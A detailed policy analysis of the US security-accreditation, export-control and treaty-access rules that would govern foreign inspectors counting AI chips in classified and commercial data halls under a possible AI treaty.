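Suppose a Dutch inspector wants to count the chips in a data hall where an intelligence agency keeps Top Secret compartmented information. Even if every originator of the classified information has agreed to tell her the number, she still needs permission to enter, because the hall is a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) with its own accreditation. A facility clearance covers a company site, but accreditation covers a specific room, including its walls, locks, cables and working procedures. If an inspection disturbs any of these, the room can lose its accreditation even if the inspector learns nothing secret.

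### Who accredits the room and who can make exceptions

The main rule is Intelligence Community Directive 705, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It lets the head of each intelligence agency accredit these facilities (SCIFs) or delegate that power to a single named accrediting official. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) provides the details and allows the accrediting official to approve a non-standard arrangement if it protects the SCIF at least as well as the standard one.

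Anything weaker needs a waiver from the agency head or one other senior official, who cannot be the accrediting official. The request must document a mission need. Hosting foreign inspectors is not an intelligence agency's mission, so an agency that didn't want them could refuse on that ground. A president who had joined an AI treaty could probably prevent such refusals by ordering agencies to treat the treaty's inspections as a mission need.

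Intelligence agencies must accept one another's SCIFs unless a facility has a waiver. If an agency waived a SCIF requirement so that inspectors could enter a shared cloud region, the region's other customers could reconsider whether to keep their data there. It would be better to design an inspection that the accrediting official can approve as an equivalent arrangement.

Directive 705 still appears on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list with a notice that the policies are under review. The technical rules have changed more. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described new standards that require radio shielding in a SCIF's walls, ceilings and doors, and expected many existing rooms to need a complete rebuild. A January 2025 memorandum gave all SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet the directive's requirements, according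 to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). In May 2026 the government withdrew the compliance plans that many contractors had built around that date, but the property firm Cushman & Wakefield advised clients to expect stricter requirements anyway. An inspectorate should therefore ask the accrediting official which version applies to the hall it wants to inspect.

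The Director of National Intelligence keeps an inventory of all SCIFs, with their locations, accreditation dates and waivers, and agencies must report changes within 30 days. That would give the government a starting point for its treaty declaration, although the inventory doesn't list chips.

### What the rules mean for a visitor

Regular staff enter a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) with two of three proofs of identity: a badge, a PIN and a biometric scan. Visitors sign a log that records their citizenship and the purpose of the visit. A cleared escort must watch uncleared visitors the whole time, and a light, sign or other signal must warn the people working inside that they are present. The security officer decides how many escorts each group needs. The rule on uncleared visitors does not mention nationality, so a foreign inspector could in principle enter a SCIF under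 it.

Some SCIFs contain smaller compartmented areas with tighter rules. In the strictest type, visitors may enter only when all information they are not approved for is in containers and out of sight. Staff cannot lock running servers in a safe as they would papers, so the operator would have to shut the servers down and remove their drives, or persuade the accrediting official that locked, covered racks are good enough.

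The specification has a separate chapter on cleared officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. An officer who works for her own government must be escorted in a room that holds information the United States does not release to her country. A British inspector would be in much the same position, and would need an escort even with a clearance. Before allied officers start work in a shared SCIF, the host must give the other agencies there at least 30 days' written notice, and each agency may add safeguards for its own information. The chapter does not apply to officers from outside the alliance, such as Dutch officers.

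Inspectors usually want to bring instruments. The specification treats cameras, audio recorders and anything that transmits by radio as high-risk. An accrediting official may admit such a device for official business if safeguards reduce the risk to low, but only if the government or a contractor owns it, so an inspectorate would probably have to borrow the host's camera. Where an agency admits risky devices, users must agree that the government may seize them for forensic examination. A device left unattended abroad can never come back into a SCIF. Hearing aids and other medical devices go through a separate review, which an inspectorate should start early.

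Officials also worry that an eavesdropper outside the room may recover information from the faint radio and electrical signals that electronic equipment gives off. The government calls protection against this TEMPEST. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, makes the final decision on any countermeasures, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (2024). Good TEMPEST protection conflicts with proposals to monitor AI chips from outside through their electrical current, because it suppresses some of the signals that a verifier might want to measure.

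The accrediting official reviews each SCIF at least every five years, or sooner if the threat or the building changes. The site's security officer must immediately report any change that affects security. The accrediting official can suspend or revoke the accreditation if conditions are unsatisfactory. The room then closes until the operator fixes the problem, and staff must move all compartmented material to another SCIF. For a data hall, that means moving live computing work to another accredited hall with enough spare chips, if one exists. A provider therefore has good reason to get the accrediting official's written agreement to the whole inspection plan before inspectors arrive.

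### Approving the system, the person and the release

The computers in an accredited room need separate approval, which Intelligence Community Directive 503 governs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* dates the directive to 2008, with an amendment in 2015. An authorizing official accepts the security risk of each system. An inspector needs this official's consent to run a command on a server, but may not need it just to look at a cabinet. A companion standard, ICS 503-04, covers access by non-Americans.

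The rules above Directive 503 changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced older policies on national security systems, the government computers that handle classified or other highly sensitive work. GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems* reported that the security baselines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology are now the mandatory minimum for all these systems. The National Law Review explained that the National Security Agency can also order any agency to take immediate action on such a system. That action could presumably include disconnecting an inspectorate's device, so a treaty would need to provide for a sudden gap in the readings.

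Directive 704, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2008), governs who is eligible for compartmented intelligence. The rules for admitting allied officers refer to a standard on waiver requests, which suggests that foreigners become eligible by exception. Clearing a standing team of inspectors from many countries this way looks unrealistic, and it is simpler to keep them uncleared and hide the intelligence from them.

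If the inspectors' findings would reveal intelligence, Directive 403 on foreign disclosure and release applies. Its supporting rules include a procedure for releases that need both consultation between agencies and the Director of National Intelligence's approval, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance*. Hall C involves several originators, so it could well need that procedure. A chip count may not fall under the directive, because it describes an agency's equipment rather than intelligence the agency has gathered. The agency should decide whether the directive covers the count before the inspection, since a disclosure official may otherwise refuse simply because nobody is sure which procedure applies.

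### Protecting the equipment from tampering

An operator can satisfy many of these rules by hiding information, since an inspector cannot reveal what was on a dark screen or a covered label. But a visitor could also leave a transmitter under a floor panel, swap a cable or plug a memory stick into a server. Shrouding equipment does not prevent this, and a shroud can even give someone a place to hide a device.

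Several rules exist at least partly for this reason. Staff must account for every telecommunications cable from where it enters the SCIF and label its exact use. Computerized diagnostic equipment must stay under control inside the room. Uncleared technicians who work on supporting systems need escorts who are both cleared and technically knowledgeable. Only US government teams may search for hidden surveillance devices, so an inspectorate cannot offer to have a neutral company check the room after its visit. A separate directive, number 731, covers supply chain risks.

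The best protection against tampering is to keep inspectors out of reach of the machines and have an American employee carry out every physical step at their request. This leaves the inspectors little opportunity to tamper, but they must then trust what the employee does or have a way to check it. If inspectors need to touch equipment, the host should record its condition beforehand and examine it afterwards.

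### Walking, reading and attaching

The work needed before and after an inspection depends heavily on what the inspector does.

| Inspection act | Prepare beforehand | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Walking through the hall | Turn off screens, cover labels, stop classified conversations, mark the route, leave phones outside | Search the route for objects, report anything classified that the visitor saw |
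| Reading chip serial numbers | Move work off the server, remove or cover its drives, approve the scanner and the release of the numbers | Compare parts and seals with the earlier record, review the scanner's memory, test the server |
| Attaching a meter or network tap | Examine the device, get TEMPEST advice, update the room's records | Sweep for surveillance devices, recount cables, review data before it leaves |

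Inspectors may need no waiver to walk through the hall, because the rules already allow escorted, uncleared visitors. The security officer can arrange the walk under procedures that the accrediting official has approved. In a compartmented area, the manager of the secret programme should also agree. The main limit is that the operator cannot hide some facts, such as the size of the hall and the number of racks. If those facts are classified, the accrediting official's consent to the visit does not replace a disclosure authorization.

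A chip's serial number is usually on a part inside the server, so someone has to open the machine or ask its software for the number. Opening the machine creates a risk of tampering, so a technically knowledgeable American should do it. A software query runs on the classified system, so the system's authorizing official has to approve it. An American operator can type the command and show the inspector only the answer, so that the inspector doesn't use the system. The accrediting official can approve a scanner if the host owns it.

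The host must still decide whether to release the numbers. A full list would reveal the hall's computing capacity and might help an adversary work out which replacement parts to tamper with. The host could reduce both risks by letting inspectors check a sample against a list that stays in the building.

**Attaching a meter or tap.** A power meter outside the SCIF's walls avoids the rules on bringing devices in, but its readings may still be sensitive, and the TEMPEST authority may object to a new connection on the room's power line. The specification prohibits emergency notification systems from using electronic equipment with parts on both sides of the wall unless the accrediting official approves it or security or safety rules require it. Officials would probably be at least as strict with a foreign meter.

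A network tap is harder to approve. A tap placed where traffic is unencrypted can copy the intelligence itself, and no official is likely to allow that. A tap placed outside the encryption equipment would record only how much data moves and when, which might be enough to detect some kinds of AI training. The accrediting official, the TEMPEST authority and the system's authorizing official would all have to agree. If the tap meant the room no longer met the standard, the agency head or the other waiver official would also have to grant a waiver. Installing a permanent device also changes the facility, which could prompt a new review of the accreditation.

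### The digital escort affair

The Department of Defense has its own limits on who may access its cloud systems. It tightened them after ProPublica revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems. The department already required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft got around this by having Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise the engineers' work.

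Subcontractors had hired the escorts, and The Japan Times (2025) reported that many could not tell whether the engineers' work posed a cybersecurity threat. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement. But ProPublica obtained a copy of a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department and reported that it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the first report.

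The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems. The rules that followed in September 2025 were narrower. The department's updated guide, quoted by ProPublica, lets "personnel from non-adversarial countries" work on its cloud systems. Their escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned. The provider must log the escort, the foreign worker, the worker's country, and every command and changed setting.

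Congress then used the annual defense law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, to require the defense secretary to bar individuals from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. The secretary also had to brief the defense committees by June 2026 and must do so annually for the next three years. If inspectors from any country had entered a defense cloud, members of Congress would probably ask about them.

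Whether the law would bar a Chinese inspector depends partly on whether it restricts people by citizenship or by location, and published accounts differ. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes section 1692 as covering citizens of the listed countries, even under American supervision. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes it as covering people located in those countries. Under a citizenship test, a Chinese official could not have access even in Virginia with an American escort. A location test might let her inspect in Virginia but stop her from opening the results in Beijing.

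The definition of access also matters. In GovWin's summary, access includes receiving information and using or maintaining a system. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025), an earlier proposed House amendment, was more detailed, covering the collection of system configurations, network architecture and performance metrics. A definition that broad would probably include collecting serial numbers and meter readings. Attaching a network tap would almost certainly count as access, but walking past covered racks is a less clear case.

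A negotiator should therefore assume that a Chinese inspector cannot examine a Defense Department cloud unless Congress changes the law. The ban could also affect inspectors from other countries. If the Dutch engineer's report goes to every treaty member, Chinese officials may learn about the system from it, which might count as indirect access.

The ban applies regardless of classification. GovWin describes it as covering the Defense Department's cloud systems generally, so it could keep Chinese inspectors out of an unclassified hall at impact level 4 or 5 as well as out of Hall B. It would apply to Hall C only if the intelligence agency there uses a Defense Department cloud. The National Security Agency might, since it is part of the department. This law would not keep Chinese inspectors out of Hall A, which is commercial.

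The Dutch engineer is in a better position because the Netherlands is not on the list of adversaries. A host could supervise her along the lines of the September rules, with an escort who understands the equipment well enough to notice tampering and a log of everything she asks to have done.

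## Dealing with export controls on what inspectors see

Hall A of the invented campus holds no classified information, so the Dutch engineer can enter it without a clearance or a security assurance. Export controls still apply to what she sees there. US law can treat showing technical information to a foreign person as an export to her home country, even if it happens in Virginia. A provider may therefore need the same licence to show her a controlled drawing as it would need to send the drawing to the Netherlands.

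The relevant export controls are in two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial products with possible military uses, including AI chips. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, other military equipment and related technical data.

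### When a look counts as an export

Under the EAR, a company "releases" technology or source code when a foreign person inspects an item, visually or otherwise, and the inspection reveals the technology or code. According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, speaking or writing to a foreign person about the technology is also a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the statutory definition of "technology", which is information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology. The number of chips in a hall is probably not technology in this sense, because it does not help anyone make a chip.

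Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export." Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Export Administration Regulations treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful residents are not foreign persons, so an American inspector could look at controlled technology without causing an export, although sending her notes to a headquarters abroad might be one.

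The ITAR definition of a release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, is similar to the EAR's. A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of a defense article reveals technical data, or when someone discusses the data with a foreign person. Giving a foreign person a password or key that opens unencrypted technical data also counts. But under the ITAR, every citizenship a person has ever held matters. If an inspector was born in China and is now a Dutch citizen, she is treated as Dutch under the EAR, but showing her technical data is also an export to China under the ITAR. An inspectorate should collect its staff's full citizenship histories before it proposes a team.

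Both definitions apply only if the inspection actually reveals controlled information. The EAR lacked this limit in the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, which listed "visual inspection by foreign nationals of U.S.-origin equipment and facilities" as a release regardless of what they learned. Commerce rewrote the definition in 2016. It explained, in statements that the Harvard Law Review essay quotes, that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not a release.

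Export law is more lenient here than classification law, which counts the opportunity to learn a secret as access. If the engineer walks past a closed, unguarded binder of chip designs, the provider has released nothing under the EAR, although she might already have had access under classification law if the binder were classified.

### Racks, cooling, logs, code and weights

An inspector can usually look at a rack of AI chips without an export authorization. She can see the server model, the number of servers and perhaps how they are cabled from the aisle. Serial numbers add little, because she can use them to identify a chip but not to learn how it works. She is more likely to need an authorization if she opens a server containing chips the provider designed itself and photographs the circuit boards in enough detail for an engineer to learn from them.

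Cooling systems are similar. Pipes and pumps show that a hall uses liquid cooling, which the provider may well advertise, but an engineering drawing with dimensions, materials and flow rates could reveal technology. The SLAC laboratory's *Deemed Export* gives reading specifications and plans as an example of a release, along with hands-on training in the use of controlled equipment. Even then, the provider needs a licence only if the drawing contains technology that the EAR control for the inspector's country. To confirm a hall's computing capacity, an inspector can usually use the total heat output instead of the drawing.

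System logs are harder to judge because their contents vary. A log that lists only when each job started, how many chips it used and when it stopped contains no information about how to build anything. But logs also record configuration settings, file names and error messages, and an error message can include several lines of source code. The provider should agree with the inspectorate on which fields to show, then export only those fields to a separate file. A lawyer can then review that file once instead of reading every log.

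The EAR expressly cover source code, so letting a foreign inspector read controlled source code is a release. They exclude object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, from deemed exports, so an inspector could watch a compiled program run, or run it herself, without the provider making a deemed export of the code. Much of the software that companies use to train AI models is public, and the EAR do not cover widely disseminated software. That leaves the developer's private code, which the developer would want to protect for commercial reasons anyway.

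According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is probably a release. Someone who copies the weights and knows the model's design has a working copy of the model. Most checks do not require access to the weights. A provider can give the inspector a hash of the weights file to use in later checks, and the hash reveals nothing about how the model works.

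The inspector's nationality determines whether a release needs a licence. Showing a drawing to a Chinese official might require a licence even if showing it to a Dutch engineer would not. A control on shipping chips to a country does not always extend to showing chip technology to its citizens in the United States, so the provider has to check the rule for each item and each member of the inspection team.

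### The permission closest to an AI inspection

A licence exception lets an exporter who meets stated conditions export without a licence. The exception that comes closest to covering an AI inspection is License Exception GOV, which covers governments and some international inspectors. Its text is in eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and four of its paragraphs are relevant.

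| Paragraph | Who benefits | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, its European counterpart | Goods and software for nuclear safeguards |
| (b) | US agencies, and partners in some US government agreements | Goods, software and technology, under conditions that vary by route |
| (c) | Governments on a list of cooperating countries, and NATO agencies | Items for their official use |
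| (d) | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Equipment, training and technology that inspectors learn at an inspection site |

Paragraph (d) grants almost exactly the permission an AI inspectorate would need. It covers technology that foreign members of an inspection team learn about by looking at US equipment or facilities, or from what people tell them during the visit. It also lets them use abroad what they learned in the United States, so an inspector can apply her knowledge of how an American plant works at her next inspection. Because the wording follows the old definition of release, it even covers some visual inspections that no longer count as exports. The permission applies only if business information stays confidential.

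But paragraph (d) applies only to one named organization and one named treaty, so an AI inspectorate cannot use it. Paragraph (a) is just as specific and doesn't cover technology. Under paragraph (c), a civil international body counts as a cooperating government only if all its members are cooperating governments. The regulation gives the United Nations as an example of a body that does not qualify. An AI inspectorate with China as a member would not qualify either.

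Copying one of these paragraphs for AI would also mean copying exclusions that matter much more for data centres than for chemical plants:

- **AI chips.** BIS's *Part 740*, in its December 2025 text, generally allowed only paragraph (b) of GOV for advanced AI chips and related software and technology going to several groups of countries, one of which includes China. A new paragraph modelled on (d) would therefore not cover them unless BIS changed that clause too. A November 2026 rule amended Part 740, so a designer should check the current wording.
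- **Encryption.** Paragraphs (a) and (c) exclude many encryption products and the technology behind them. Data centres use encryption throughout, and so would most monitoring devices.
- **Powerful computers.** Under (a) and (d), nationals of a short list of countries, including Iran and North Korea, need permission from BIS before they use certain high-performance computers that someone has upgraded with equipment exported under GOV. The restriction covers remote use as well.
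- **Cybersecurity tools.** Paragraph (c) excludes a class of these, which could include software for examining a network.
- **Samples.** Paragraph (d) does not let the OPCW take samples collected in the United States out of the country. The closest equivalents in a data centre would be copied logs, code or weights.

### Whether paragraph (b) could already serve an AI agreement

Paragraph (b) does not depend on a named inspectorate and, unlike paragraph (c), does not require every member of an international body to be a cooperating government. One of its provisions covers exports that support a US government agreement with a foreign government or an international organization, if the agreement is in force, the law authorizes it and the president can control it by other means. The head of the responsible department, or a designee, must give the exporter written authorization that lists the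 items, the recipients and any limits on releasing technology to foreigners. The exporter also needs a contract with a US agency to provide the items in support of the agreement.

Suppose the United States joins an AI treaty and the president puts the Department of Energy in charge of inspections. The department could write to the provider authorizing it to show the inspectorate's staff the racks, selected log fields and cooling capacity in Hall A, but no source code. The department would then sign a contract for the provider to host the visits, perhaps for a small fee. On a plain reading, the Dutch engineer could look at everything on the list without a separate export licence.

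Paragraph (b) also permits exports that the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy requests or directs in writing, and this provision does not mention an agreement or a contract. Because the Army is the customer for Hall B, an Army letter might satisfy the EAR there. The Army would still need to authorize disclosure of anything classified.

A lawyer could object that paragraph (b) serves the US government's own purposes. Under its opening lines, international organizations do not count as US agencies and may not receive shipments except in one narrow case, but a later line expressly covers agreements with them. BIS would have to reconcile the two. The provider should ask for a written answer before the first visit, because by using a licence exception it certifies that it has met the conditions.

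A political declaration would probably not be enough, because it would be hard to describe as an agreement in force that US law authorizes. The "Manchester Compact" that Britain is seeking would have this problem if it turned out to be a set of principles. A reluctant provider could also refuse to sign the required contract, unless some other law compelled it to.

Paragraph (b) is surprisingly open to Chinese inspectors. It is the part of GOV that the December 2025 rules left available for AI-chip technology going to China. Its ban on supplying the military, police and intelligence services of certain governments covers Iran and North Korea but not China. However, the EAR separately restrict military-intelligence users, and the ban on Chinese access to Defense Department cloud systems would still apply. BIS can also suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. Paragraph (b) could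 probably support a trial inspection or an agreement with an ally, but another country would be unwise to open its own data centres in return for permission that BIS can withdraw so easily.

### Military technical data

No Commerce Department exception can authorize the release of information that only the State Department controls. That information falls under the ITAR, which have their own licensing system and require a licence for any "oral, visual or documentary disclosure" of technical data to foreign persons unless an exemption applies (eCFR).

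The chips in a military data hall are mostly commercial products, so the EAR cover them. ITAR problems come mainly from what customers store on the machines. For example, the two contractors in Hall B might keep missile drawings there. ITAR technical data does not have to be classified, so an unclassified government hall at impact level 4 or 5 may hold a lot of it, and even Hall A could hold some if a defense supplier rents space there. The site inventory should record which customers keep ITAR data in each hall.

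Section 125.5 of the ITAR contains an exemption useful to inspectors from friendly countries. It lets a company disclose unclassified technical data during a plant visit that a US agency has approved, within the limits of the approval. The Defense Department likewise accepts an approved visit request as an export exemption for government programmes.

Chinese inspectors face a much higher barrier. Section 126.1 lists China among the countries whose licences the State Department denies as a matter of policy, and most exemptions do not apply to those countries. Congress also suspended arms export licences for China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. The president can lift that suspension by reporting to Congress that it is in the national interest, and past presidents did so for individual satellite exports. The State Department can make exceptions to its own regulations in the government's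 interest, but it cannot waive the statute. An administration could in theory use both powers for an AI inspection, but it would find it very hard to defend showing American weapons data to Chinese officials.

Avoiding a release of technical data is much easier. An inspector can stand next to a server full of missile drawings without learning anything from them if the drives stay encrypted, the screens stay off and nobody gives her a key. She does not need to see the drawings to check how much computing power a hall has used.

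### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

Inspecting a data centre and testing an AI model raise different export problems. A treaty might require inspectors to confirm that a model passes safety tests, which they could do by sending it questions over the internet. BIS had long held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies relied on.

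On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, departed from that view. In a letter to the AI developer Anthropic, he required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models to any destination or any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone.

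The directive was aimed at users in general, but its wording was broad enough to cover inspectors. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators who test a model's safety, and for security researchers who use models to find weaknesses in their own systems. A ban on all foreign persons covers foreigners in all three groups. If an AI inspectorate had been testing Fable that week, its foreign staff would have needed licences to continue.

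The legal basis for the requirement was weak. Lutnick cited a law on emerging technologies and a rule on military-intelligence users in particular countries, but applied the requirement worldwide. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who receives a model's answers never sees its weights, design or source code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code too, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. A bill in Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators doubt it has that power now.

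On 26 June Lutnick waived the requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex. His letter, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also covered those organizations' foreign employees. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer had sued by then, but the withdrawal did not settle whether answering a foreigner's question can be an export.

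The annex could be a useful precedent for a treaty because it freed named organizations and their foreign staff from a licence requirement without a separate application for each person. But the original order came quickly, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that it had no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reported. A single department could therefore stop inspectors from testing a model even if every other department supported the inspection.

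### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies had been using American AI chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

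Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a measure of chip speed), or about 760 H100 chips, at one data centre or several linked ones. An inspector who counts racks uses no computing power. Even a Chinese inspectorate that reran part of a training job to check a provider's records could probably stay well below the threshold. The rule also covers exports and transfers abroad, so it should rarely affect an inspection of chips that have never left the United States. It could matter more when inspectors visit an American provider's data centre in, for example, Malaysia.

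The same rule removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The EAR now has no general entry written for the weights of advanced AI models. Giving an inspector the weights may still be a release, but whether it needs a licence depends on other controls or on a letter like the one Anthropic received. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place powerful models in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Under the December 2025 rules, the only part of GOV available for that category covers exports by or to a US agency, unless BIS writes a specific exception.

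### Sending verification equipment abroad

American inspectors, or an international inspectorate using American equipment, would also face export controls on the equipment they take to other countries. A camera or simple power meter may need no licence for most countries. A network recorder that encrypts its data could fall under the encryption controls, and a server for rerunning training jobs might contain AI chips that the United States restricts. The November rule added licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts some American companies there, but it is unclear whether an international inspectorate would qualify.

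The nuclear rules offer an example of a standing permission for equipment. Under paragraph (a) of GOV, exporters may send goods and software to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The agency may then take them to any country for safeguards work, provided it keeps control of them or otherwise safeguards them. It must return them to one of those offices when it no longer needs them. An AI inspectorate might leave a recorder in a data hall for a year, so it would need seals or regular checks to show that the host had not taken the device apart.

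The OPCW's permission also covers the technology needed to maintain, repair and operate the equipment, whereas the nuclear paragraph covers only goods and software. An AI inspectorate would need repair instructions as well as devices, particularly if it wanted its own engineers to check the devices for tampering.

Until an AI inspectorate has its own permission, the US government could export the equipment itself. Paragraph (b) covers exports by a US agency for a legally authorized programme with foreign governments or international organizations. The agency could own the recorders and lend them to the inspectorate. But the exception does not override other laws, and a host country might distrust a device that belongs to the US government.

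Simpler equipment would reduce the problem, because a recorder built from ordinary commercial parts needs fewer permissions than one containing restricted chips. Publishing the recorder's design would also help. The EAR generally do not cover published technology, although they would still apply to the device itself.

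## Choosing how much access the treaty gives

At every step so far, an inspector has needed permission from offices that are mostly free to refuse. A treaty can settle much of this in advance by setting how much its inspectors may see. Negotiators can choose from four models, all taken from nuclear, chemical or missile agreements. A treaty can let each country keep inspectors out of secret places, admit inspectors but let the host cover up what is secret, require companies to show inspectors specified secrets, or keep inspectors outside and let them check what comes out. The United States has accepted all four on its own territory, so each has American rules and experience to draw on.

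### Excluding secret places

In 1967 many countries without nuclear weapons objected that the planned Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would subject them to inspections but exempt the nuclear powers. President Lyndon Johnson replied that the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Both US agreements with the agency now include this exception, called the national security exclusion.

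Under the 1980 agreement, the United States lists eligible nuclear facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. Under the Additional Protocol, signed in 1998, the United States also declares a wider range of nuclear activities, and inspectors can ask to visit them to check the declaration. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Additional Protocol*, the American text is nearly identical to the one for countries without nuclear weapons, apart from the national security exclusion.

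The exclusion is broad. The Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019) applies it to any space that the department owns, leases, funds or uses, now or in the past, if the space is connected with national security or homeland defense, including through infrastructure or supply. Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover every cloud hall that the department rents. The department also excludes other facilities whose "proximity to or association with" a defense site could give inspectors access to it, so a commercial hall could be off limits if it is next to one that the Army rents.

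Any of six agencies can invoke the exclusion on its own: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Commerce and State, the Central Intelligence Agency and the NRC. Within the Department of Defense, the military services and other components have 60 days to review each proposed declaration. If they lack the information to decide, they exclude the activity until they have it. They can also withdraw a facility that the IAEA is already inspecting, for a set period or indefinitely. If officials disagree during a visit and the treaty's deadlines leave no time to settle the matter, the department's representatives apply the exclusion.

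The company has little say in how much access the treaty gives. Under a defense procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, a contractor that must report an activity under the protocol notifies the Defense Department's program manager, who then carries out a security assessment. Congress has put part of the exclusion into statute. *Protection of certain information*, in the US Code, bars IAEA inspections under the protocol at Defense or Energy Department sites of direct national security significance, and the Code extends the exclusion to environmental sampling.

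This model protects secrets best of the four, because officials exclude activities before the declaration goes out and the IAEA may not learn that they exist. The department's policy is to try managed access first and to use the exclusion only where managed access would not protect its secrets. But once the department applies the exclusion, its instruction does not require it to offer inspectors any other evidence.

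The loss of confidence was tolerable in the nuclear case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Nobody was relying on the IAEA to show that it had none. Inspections of American civil plants mostly showed that the United States would accept some of the burden it asked others to bear. An AI treaty that limited American computing would depend on inspections to show that the United States was complying. If the treaty copied the nuclear exclusion, the United States could move prohibited work into a defense data hall without breaking any inspection rule.

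A negotiator who has to accept an exclusion can still limit it. The treaty could cap the number of chips in excluded halls, require each country to declare how many halls it has excluded, or make every exclusion expire unless a senior official renews it. The exclusion in the Defense Department's instruction has none of these limits, but it does not apply to US government assets abroad. The United States would have to protect a classified hall in an allied country through its agreements with that country.

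### Admitting inspectors and covering what is secret

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes the opposite approach and lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW sends the team, and no inspector may come from the country that requested the inspection or the country being inspected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to name the site to the host country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. The two sides can use part of that time to negotiate the site's perimeter. The inspection can last up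 to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

Before the inspectors go in, the host can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate what they may see in each place. The host may then:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronics
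- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- restrict chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present
- let inspectors see only a set number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some parts of the site

Under random selective access, inspectors may choose a limited number of buildings to enter. This protects most of the site while leaving the host unsure which parts it will have to open. The method is much more likely to catch a violation spread across several buildings than one confined to a single building. Suppose inspectors may choose 5 of 20 identical-looking buildings. If the violation occupies one building, they have a 25 percent chance of picking it. If it occupies four, they have about a 72 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

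Managed access differs from exclusion because the host still has duties after it covers something. It must allow as much access as it can, taking account of constitutional rights over property and searches. It may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use them to hide a violation. If it gives less than full access, the annex requires it to make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way, though that effort may not convince anyone. For example, the host could lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

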